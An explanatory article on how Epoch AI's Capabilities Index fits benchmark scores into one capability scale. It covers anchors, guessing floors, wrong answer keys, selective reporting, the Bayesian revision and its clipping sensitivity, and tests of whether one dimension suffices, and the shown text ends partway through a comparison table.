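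Anthropic ran into the linking problem when it made its own version of the index. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's program and added its internal benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and internal data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same formula.

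### An average score in place of an answer

The ECI takes a formula meant for single answers and applies it to average scores, some of which aren't shares of correct answers. For example, Ho and colleagues' list includes a creative-writing test scored by the mean mark from a scoring guide and a collection of games scored by average progress.

Averaging also changes what the slope means. Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a sign of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. To see why, suppose a benchmark's questions all have a slope of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4.

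| Capability | One question of difficulty 0 | Average over the whole benchmark | ECI formula with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 91% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 95% |

A system whose capability rises from 0 to 1 gets much better at medium-difficulty questions but hardly changes on the easiest and hardest ones, so its average score rises slowly. The benchmark behaves almost like a single question with a slope of 0.5, although every question in it has a slope of 1. A benchmark can therefore have a shallow slope because its tasks vary widely in difficulty, or because the tasks separate systems poorly. The average scores can't show which is the case for WeirdML.

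The values in the table match closely in the middle and less well at the top. A system with a capability of 6 averages about 98%, but the formula with slope 0.5 gives that score at a capability of about 8. The error comes entirely from the shape of the curve, which is a reason to test other curves against the logistic one.

The formula also fits poorly in the middle if a benchmark's questions fall into two clusters. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3. A system at 0 averages 50%, and a system at 1 averages only 55%, because both can answer nearly all of the easy half and little of the hard half. As capability increases, scores rise, flatten and rise again, and no single difficulty and slope can reproduce that pattern.

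Using average scores also makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight without adding any new answers. Suppose a system scores 50% on one benchmark and 73% on another, and both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The least-squares fit predicts the average, 61.5%, for both, which puts the system's estimated capability at 0.47. If the second benchmark is split into two and the system scores 73% on each, the average of the three scores is 65.3% and the estimated capability rises to 0.63.

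The formula also has no term for the number of questions. MMLU, with thousands of questions, and FrontierMath Tier 4, with a few dozen, each supply one score per system. The current version of the ECI partly compensates by estimating how noisy each benchmark is, so a benchmark whose scores scatter widely has less influence. This doesn't solve the splitting problem, because the fit treats scores on the two halves of a split benchmark as separate evidence, even though a system that is unusually good at one kind of task will do unusually well on both.

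Question-level data would avoid much of this. The questions would stay the same however people grouped them, and researchers could estimate each question's slope separately from the spread of difficulties. Such data are scarce, but Ho and colleagues consider fitting the model to individual questions a promising next step.

### Floors, ceilings and wrong answer keys

A benchmark's real floor and ceiling affect the fit because the ECI's curve always runs from 0% to 100%. Suppose two systems take a four-option test with a slope of 1, and their capabilities are four and six units below its difficulty. With guessing, they score about 26% and 25%. The ECI formula has no guessing term, so it would place both about one unit below the difficulty, nearly erasing the two-unit difference between them.

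Guessing also distorts the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores above 50%, so the benchmark appears easier than it is. The many scores near 25% also make the fitted curve shallower.

Wrong answer keys cause the opposite problem. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%. Systems four and six units above the benchmark's difficulty then score about 88% and 90%, and the formula would place both about two units above it. When stronger systems also score 90%, the fit has to raise the benchmark's difficulty or flatten its slope to match those scores.

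When both limits are known, the correction is simple:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a score of 60% is rescaled to 50%, so the benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which systems score 60%. The ECI formula has no term for the floor or the ceiling, so any adjustment for them has to happen before the fit. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuilt version of the index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes the floor in the formula, so its curves start at 25% for tests with four options. It has no ceilings yet, but the post proposes adding them next so that the fit doesn't treat saturation as extreme difficulty.

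A floor of 25% can also be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, Epoch AI recorded average scores of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. These systems often failed to give their answer in the required format, which earns no points. With a floor of 25%, the adjusted score for Yi-34B-Chat would be below zero.

Ceilings are harder to determine, because nobody knows how many answer keys are wrong until someone checks them. Scores alone aren't enough to estimate the ceiling. If the best systems have stopped at 90%, the remaining questions may have wrong keys or may be very hard, and the scores look the same either way.

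Epoch AI avoids the infinite log-odds of perfect and zero scores by changing 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1% before fitting.

### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Benchmark developers usually aim for tasks that current systems can't do, so a new benchmark starts with scores close to 0%. If no system has scored near 50%, estimating the difficulty means extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. In the earlier edition of the index, the highest listed score on FrontierMath's first three tiers was 27%, and more than half of the scores were 5% or lower.

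Small errors matter a great deal in such an extension. Suppose two systems have capabilities of 0 and 1, and the first scores 2% on a new benchmark. The second system's score then determines both the slope and the difficulty:

| Score of the second system | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.42 | 9.4 |
| 4% | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.1 |

If the true score is 4%, measuring it one point too high lowers the estimated difficulty by 1.4, while measuring it one point too low raises the estimate by 3.9. Chance errors in either direction are about equally likely, but those that lower the score change the estimate much more, so difficulty estimates are too high on average.

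Ho and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their index. They also find that the difficulties of the newest benchmarks are much more uncertain than those of the others. The capability estimates of the strongest systems depend most on these benchmarks, because those systems score close to 100% on many of the older ones. A recent speed-up would have to show at the top of the scale, where the difficulties are least certain.

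## Choosing the scores, fixing the unit and stating the uncertainty

### Which scores go in

Every capability in the index depends on which scores go into the fit. Ho and colleagues took their 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's public collection, which combines Epoch AI's own tests with results from outside sources. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself: FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, two other mathematics sets, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can repair faults in real software. It uses the same documented settings for every system it tests.

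The collection has since grown. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks, while its newer *Included benchmarks* lists 59, which support published values for 264 systems. Thirteen are Epoch AI's own evaluations, and four of those are FrontierMath entries, the old and corrected versions of Tiers 1–3 and of Tier 4. Most Tier 4 problems are the same in both versions, so FrontierMath gets extra weight for a system with scores on both, which is the splitting problem Ho and colleagues warned about. Dropping the old versions would remove the duplication, but also the links through systems tested only on those versions.

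Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Scores must also fall between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo-style ratings. To cover a wider range of difficulty, it added older benchmarks, using scores from developers' technical reports. Preferring unsaturated benchmarks keeps the index useful for new systems, but it also continually adds benchmarks with few high scores, whose difficulty is the hardest to estimate.

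Choosing which systems to include also takes judgement. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited systems and left out versions with software built for one benchmark. Such a version is rarely tested on other benchmarks, so it would not help link them, and its one high score would overstate its general capability.

When a system had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is reasonable if the settings differ in quality, but it can also make a system that many people have tested look slightly better than an equally capable system with a single score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best of four attempts will typically be about three points above the average attempt.

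### Scores that are missing for a reason

More than four-fifths of the cells in the 2025 table were empty, and the gaps were not random. Testers have little reason to run a new system on a test that earlier systems had already saturated, and Epoch AI concentrates on systems plausibly at the frontier.

Skipping a benchmark because it is far too easy for a system does little harm. The remaining scores still follow the response curves, so the estimates become less precise but not biased. Bias arises when the decision to publish a score depends on how well the system happened to do.

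Suppose a system takes four benchmarks, each with a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the system's capability, so the formula predicts 50% on all four. Because the system is better at some tasks than others, it scores 60% on two of them and 40% on the other two. Fitting all four scores gives the correct capability. If the developer publishes only the two 60% scores, the estimate is too high by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 units. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, the same omission raises the estimate by about four points.

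Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick their best results. It guards against this mainly by including its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they flatter the developer. This protection is weakest for the older benchmarks, where Epoch AI relied on developers' reports. Inflated scores for early systems would understate later progress, while inflated scores for recent systems would overstate it.

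Developers can also train systems to do well on particular benchmarks, and no rule about missing scores can correct for that. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far those systems trail closed ones.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

However many scores the index contains, they can't determine where zero lies or how long a unit is. Suppose a system has a capability of 2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The formula predicts a score of σ(1), or 73%. Adding 100 to both capability and difficulty leaves the prediction at 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Multiplying both by 10 and dividing the slope by 10 also leaves it at 73%. In symbols, for any shift δ and any positive factor k:

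$$\alpha\big((C+\delta)-(D+\delta)\big) = \alpha(C-D), \qquad \frac{\alpha}{k}\,(kC-kD) = \alpha(C-D)$$

Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit. The choice can't create or hide a speed-up, because it multiplies the gain in every period by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande by giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 therefore means an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, and each additional unit adds 1 to the log-odds of that score. Their capability estimates of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. When they repeated the fit with other benchmarks as anchors, the estimates changed only slightly.

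The ECI uses two systems as anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two scales differ only in zero and unit, so a straight line converts one to the other. With the 2025 estimates of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 release) and 2.65 for GPT-5, the conversion is

$$\text{ECI} \approx 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - 1.81}{2.65 - 1.81} \approx 130 + 23.8\,(C - 1.81)$$

One of the 2025 units is thus about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4's 1.60 becomes about 125. Slopes are per unit, so they are divided by 24. WinoGrande's slope of 1 per unit becomes about 0.042 per ECI point, roughly half that of WeirdML, and its difficulty becomes about 87. With a slope this shallow, a system would need to gain about 66 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the benchmark.

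The conversion is approximate because the capability of 2.65 is for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, while the ECI lists its anchor only as GPT-5. If the anchor's capability were 2.60, one unit would be about 25 points and GPT-4 would score 124.7. GPT-4's score hardly changes because it is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The score of a system two units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would change by about three points.

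Epoch AI says that it may revisit the anchors as new systems and benchmarks arrive, which would change all the published numbers.

### Testing the choice of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, to see how much the choice of benchmarks affects the estimated yearly growth of the frontier. The estimate with the full set is 0.55 units a year. Across the refits, the median was 0.54 and the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.64, or about 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

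The median shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the estimate. The interval still extends about a fifth of the estimate on either side, which is wide. Some of the spread may come from the unit rather than from progress, because the slope of a single benchmark defines one unit and each fit re-estimates the other slopes relative to it.

Dropping benchmarks at random and refitting can't show what would happen with a different kind of benchmark, since every refit draws on the same pool. Ho and colleagues think their pool leans towards mathematics and reasoning and has few economically realistic tasks. If systems improved faster at mathematics than at office work, almost every random subset would have the same bias, and the refits would agree with one another.

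Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their systems to well-known benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had ever publicly reported a score on it. Because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine reported benchmarks that remained with the ten unreported ones that had the most scores.

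Ho and colleagues then estimated every system's capability twice, once from each group. Separate fits have different zeros and units, so they anchored each pair of fits to a shared benchmark and repeated the comparison with many different anchors. On average, the capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. They call this a sixth of a year of progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth.

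To judge whether 0.12 could be chance, they randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups of equal size, 100 times for each anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of these divisions produced a gap as large as the real one, so the result is not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect of this size, and the gap is in the direction that tuning would produce.

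The test also can't show whether tuning has become stronger over time, because it averages over all systems. That question matters most for the speed of progress. If tuning raised every system's score by the same amount, it would drop out of any comparison between systems, so it would look like faster progress only if it had become stronger.

Ho and colleagues started their data in 2023 because earlier scores are sparse. They also tested this choice by adding about 100 older scores. The scale barely changed, with GPT-4 moving from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61, but the estimated growth rate fell to 0.42 units a year over the longer period.

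### From one best fit to a range of plausible values

The 2025 method produced one best-fit value for each system's capability. To draw error bars, Ho and colleagues moved one system's capability away from that value until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. A long bar means that the scores determine the value only loosely. The 5% is a convention, so the bar has no stated probability of containing the right value.

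Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI presented a Bayesian replacement on 4 November 2026. According to the summary on Barry's Epoch AI staff page, the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch AI compare systems directly.

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores. It then weighs each possible set of values by how probable that set makes the actual scores. Epoch AI generates thousands of plausible sets, called draws. Each draw contains a capability for every system and a difficulty, a slope and a noise level for every benchmark. A system's published ECI is its average capability over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

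To calculate how probable a score is, the model needs a rule for how far scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score from the ECI formula and σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b, then

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

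The variance of this distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1). Since κ + 1 equals 1/(4σ_b²), the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With σ_b at 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points where the formula predicts 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%. A score 5 points below a predicted 50% is therefore within the ordinary scatter, but a score 5 points below a predicted 99% is strong evidence against the estimate. The old least-squares fit penalized both misses equally, whereas the new model gives much more weight to scores close to the ceiling or the floor.

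The priors for capability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale, so they favour no particular level. The prior for slopes has more influence. It assumes that slopes vary around a typical value, and the model estimates the amount of variation from all the benchmarks together. If the spread parameter is 0.5, the centre of Epoch AI's prior for it, about two-thirds of slopes lie between 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical one. When a new benchmark has only a few scores near zero, its estimated slope depends partly on the slopes of the other benchmarks. This should make its difficulty estimate less erratic, though it can't replace the missing high scores.

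On the raw scale, Epoch AI fixes the zero by making the difficulties add up to zero, and the unit by making the slopes multiply to 1. These are temporary conventions. Afterwards it converts each draw separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. Three invented draws show what this does to other systems:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
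| GPT-5, raw | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| ECI points per raw unit | 10.0 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| System P, raw 3.0 in every draw | 140.0 | 140.0 | 140.0 |
| System Q, raw 4.9 in every draw | 159.0 | 161.1 | 157.3 |
| System R, raw 5.0 in every draw | 160.0 | 162.2 | 158.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty on the final scale because Epoch AI uses them to define it. Their raw uncertainty is transferred to the other systems, most of all to those outside the range between these two anchors. In this example, System R's raw capability is the same in every draw, but its ECI varies by four points. System P, halfway between the anchors, has the same ECI in every draw.

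The table also shows why Epoch AI can now compare systems better. R is ahead of Q in every draw, although their ranges overlap so heavily that the two intervals alone might make the systems seem indistinguishable. The share of draws in which one system beats another is the probability, according to the model, that it is more capable. That probability depends on the model being right, because the draws do not allow for a wrong curve or a biased choice of benchmarks.

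### What to do with a score of 100%

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so the Bayesian model replaces such scores with 0.1% and 99.9%, which is called clipping. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objected that the results depend on the choice of replacement values. The post appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 17 November, less than two weeks after Epoch AI announced the new model.

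For example, suppose a system takes two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. It scores 100% on the first, which has a difficulty of 0, and 50% on the second, which has a difficulty of 3. The second score alone implies a capability of 3, for which the formula gives an expected score of about 95% on the first benchmark. The table shows the capability that best fits both scores under three replacements for the 100%.

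| Replacement for 100% | Least squares | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| 99.9% | 3.03 | 3.36 |
| 99.99% | 3.03 | 3.54 |

Under least squares, the choice of replacement value makes almost no difference, because 99% and 99.99% are less than one percentage point apart. The beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9%, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, divides that distance by ten, so each step raises the estimate by a similar amount. The scores give no basis for choosing one of these values over another. The old index included the same scores, but they had little effect under its method.

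The example exaggerates the effect on a typical system. Epoch AI's admission rule ensures that every system has at least four scores away from the extremes, and these limit how far the estimate can move. With four scores of 50% on benchmarks of difficulty 3, the gap between the highest and lowest beta estimates shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15, or from 4 ECI points to 1.5 if the slopes are 0.1 per point. But a strong system may have perfect scores on several old benchmarks, which all pull its estimate in the same direction. The real fit can also adjust a benchmark's slope and difficulty instead of a system's capability, so this example can't predict how far any published value would move.

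Perfect scores come mostly from the strongest systems, which are mostly recent, and zeros come mostly from weak systems on hard tests. Replacing these scores with different values could therefore stretch or shrink the two ends of the scale more than the middle. This would change the ratio between early and late gains, which a change of anchors would not do.

A model based on the number of right answers would not need clipping. A system with a 98% chance on each question will get all of 40 questions right 45% of the time, but it will almost never get all of 14,000 right. Under such a model, a perfect score on 14,000 questions is therefore much stronger evidence of ability than a perfect score on 40, whereas clipping records both as 99.9%. But the model needs the number of questions in each benchmark, and some benchmarks in the index, such as the creative-writing test, have no right answers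 to count.

### How far published values move

New data change the estimates even when the method stays the same. The next table shows some of the 2025 estimates, converted to ECI points with the formula above, beside the values Epoch AI published in September 2026, before the Bayesian revision.

| System | 2025 estimate, in its own units | Converted to ECI | September 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
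| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

Most values moved by one or two points, or about one or two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Shifts of this size can change the order of models with similar scores. In the 2025 estimates, o1-mini was ahead of GPT-4.5 and o1 was ahead of Claude Opus 4, but both orders had reversed by September 2026. Some of the movement may come from reasoning settings, because the 2025 estimates for several of these systems apply to a particular setting.

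Scores for weaker and less tested systems shifted similarly. Falcon-180B fell from 114.0 in the edition with 39 benchmarks to 111.7 in September 2026, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 113.6 to 112.7, so Qwen2.5-Coder-7B now ranks higher. The larger difference for GPT-5 mini is harder to interpret, because an earlier Epoch AI edition listed it at 142.0 for its medium setting, while the September edition lists it at 145.9 without naming a setting.

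The September edition already had 90% intervals, which vary greatly in width. The interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to the upper anchor. It is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the highest system on the frontier list at 162.5, and 17.8 points wide for the early open system LLaMA-7B, at 96.0. Intervals are wider for systems that are far from the anchors or have sparse or extreme scores.

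Any estimate of a speed-up depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Its interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes the 130 assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later. At their published values, the two systems are 3.8 points apart, or about 3 points a year. The next 20 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, took less than 14 months, or about 18 points a year, which is about six times the earlier pace. The ratio is about four and a half with the 2025 estimate for GPT-4, and about two and a half with GPT-4 at the bottom of its interval. With GPT-4 at the top, there was no progress in the first period and the ratio has no meaning. The later period was faster on this index throughout that range, but a shift of a few points in GPT-4's score changes the size of the speed-up by more than a factor of two.

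## Testing whether one number is enough

The interval around GPT-4's score accounts for noisy and missing results, but it is calculated on the assumption that a single capability explains all of a system's results. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. For the index, the important questions are how large the error is and whether it can distort a growth curve.

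Scores are one-dimensional if a single number for each system predicts all of its scores apart from random variation. Every response curve in the ECI rises with capability, so under this model a less capable system can outscore a more capable one on a benchmark only by chance.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark both have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. System S scores 88% on mathematics and 50% on programming, and system T scores the reverse. The least-squares fit gives both systems a capability of about 0.8 and predicts 69% for all four scores, so each prediction is off by 19 points. Two systems are too few to rule out luck, but if other systems from T's developer also score above their predictions on programming and below them on mathematics, luck becomes a poor explanation and the scores probably have a second dimension.

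### Where the predictions miss

The difference between an actual score and the predicted one is a residual. R² summarises the residuals on a benchmark:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average score}}$$

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the fit does no better than predicting the benchmark's average score for every system. For the 2025 index, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, these values correspond to typical errors of about 13 and 11 points.

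That is a good fit for so simple a formula, but it looks better than it is for two reasons. The formula was fitted to the same scores it then predicted, and R² rises with the variety of the systems. With typical errors of 12 points, R² is 0.77 if the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.36 if it is 15. An index can therefore fit well across three years of systems but poorly among those released in the same few months.

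The formula also predicts some benchmarks badly, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, the 2025 fit predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests systems on images as well as text, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

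### A second component

Principal component analysis looks for such patterns across all benchmarks at once. With two benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming, each system is a point on a chart with one score on each axis. If systems that score high on one tend to score high on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first component is the direction along the cloud's length, and the second is the direction across its width. The arithmetic is the same with more benchmarks, and each component is a list of weights showing how much each benchmark contributes to it.

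In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the ECI's data. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and systems with at least eight scores. The method needs a complete table, so he filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar systems' scores.

The first component captured about half of the variance in the scores, far more than the 5% or so that a component would capture on average if 20 benchmarks had nothing in common. All the weights that Burnham lists for it are positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A system that does better on nearly every benchmark therefore scores higher on this component, as we would expect from a measure of general capability.

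The second component contrasts two groups of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
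| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A system scores high on "Claudiness" if it is good at long practical tasks and worse at vision and mathematics than expected from its general capability. The nickname comes from the ranking, in which the five highest systems were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The first was far larger, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Filling gaps by copying from similar systems adds some doubt about the second component, because it tends to strengthen patterns already in the table. Burnham also chose the component's name after seeing the result. Still, the component matches the misses on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, and it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on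 programming.

This component also affects the ECI's unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the scale's two anchors, are at opposite ends of it. If Epoch AI added many tests of practical computer work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rise relative to GPT-5 and the raw gap between them would shrink. Since that gap always counts as 20 points, every other gap would grow. All progress would then look faster in points per year, but it would not falsely appear to accelerate.

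Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want systems that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

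Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its systems exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, the index would partly reflect where developers spend their money, and its slope could change if their priorities did. A test of a truly unusual skill might settle the question, but Burnham points out that nobody outside the companies knows what the systems were trained on.

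### Separate indices for separate subjects

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised system may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the systems' capabilities, using scores from that subject alone. A system needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the subject. A system with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a system with a general ECI of 160.

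The first use of these indices supports Burnham's finding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' subject scores with their general scores. Most generations show an advantage in software, but the deficit in mathematics may be closing, because the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within one point of their general ECI. A subject score based on two benchmarks is noisy, though, so a gap of a point or two for one system means little.

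The subject indices can't show whether mathematics or programming has sped up, because their construction makes all subjects grow at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose that systems gain two units of log-odds a year on mathematics tests and one unit on software tests. A joint fit can represent this with a single capability that rises by one unit a year, if it gives the mathematics tests a slope of 2 and the software tests a slope of 1. Each subject index divides the subject's gain by its slope, so both indices grow by one unit a year, and the faster progress in mathematics appears in the slopes instead.

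Epoch AI says the indices can still reveal changes in relative position, such as a one-off jump or a family of systems going from below average to above average in a subject.

Epoch AI used a different procedure for its cybersecurity index because the general index has almost no tests of hacking. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, refitted all the benchmarks together using the older least-squares method, and estimated the subject scores from that fit. Some systems, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but too few other results for a general one.

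### People and AI systems on one axis

One dimension is much more clearly inadequate when people take the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, skilled people without training in the subject score 22%, slightly below chance, while specialists score 81% and the best AI system scores 95%. The order reverses on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, where most people score almost perfectly and many AI systems do badly.

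Suppose an AI system does better than a person on science questions, but the person does better on puzzles. If each has a single capability number, the formula predicts that whichever has the higher number will do better on both benchmarks, so it can't reproduce both results. The least-squares fit can only reduce the error by flattening one benchmark's slope until that benchmark hardly distinguishes anyone. A single scale fits a group of AI systems better because they tend to be strong and weak on the same benchmarks. The ECI's difficulties therefore describe how hard tasks are for AI systems, and Epoch AI cautions that they don't show how hard the tasks are for people.

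The team that rebuilt the index with guessing floors in its formula ran into this problem when it added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. For its one-number version it removed eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then built a second version with four abilities for each test-taker, θ₁ to θ₄:

$$\text{expected score} = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma(a_{b1}\theta_1 + a_{b2}\theta_2 + a_{b3}\theta_3 + a_{b4}\theta_4 - d_b)$$

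Here g_b is the guessing floor of benchmark b, d_b sets its difficulty, and the positive weights a_b1 to a_b4 determine how much the benchmark draws on each ability. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The team also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

Even the additive version needed help. The scores fill only 6% of the table, and an average test-taker has about six of them, from which the fit must estimate four abilities. Many different sets of abilities explain so few scores equally well. In the first attempts, separate runs on the same data ended with different axes. The team therefore imposed two assumptions. An expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. Each new release in a family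 of AI systems was also expected to improve on the last, although the data could overrule this. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes, which the team named after the benchmarks that define them:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI systems against people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average adults, below every other group |
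| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists in late August 2026 |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but only because nobody ran recent systems on these tests |

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than the one-number version, by about 1,000 on a measure with a margin of error of 33. That comparison includes the human groups and the tests that people find easy, where a single number works worst, so it can't show how much four abilities would improve an index of AI systems alone.

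The results are also less stable than the single set of axes suggests. Four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the others but placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and moved 18 older or small AI systems. If the trend continues, AI systems will pass committees of experts in mid-2027 based on the other six runs, but will soon pass every human group based on these four. The improvement assumption, which the ECI does not make, is also a problem for studying growth, because it builds steady progress into the estimates wherever scores are scarce.

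### The case for keeping one number

A single number can be useful if it predicts most scores well, even if it doesn't capture everything. The most detailed test of this comes from outside the ECI. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks. They specified six possible structures of ability in advance and measured how well each one reproduced the correlations between answers. The benchmarks have too many questions to fit at once, so the researchers fitted the structures to many random samples of questions. They also measured how well each structure predicted answers they had held back.

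For the predictions they used the AUC, which is the chance that a fitted model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Four of the six structures show the pattern:

| Structure of ability | Mismatch with observed correlations | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
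| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
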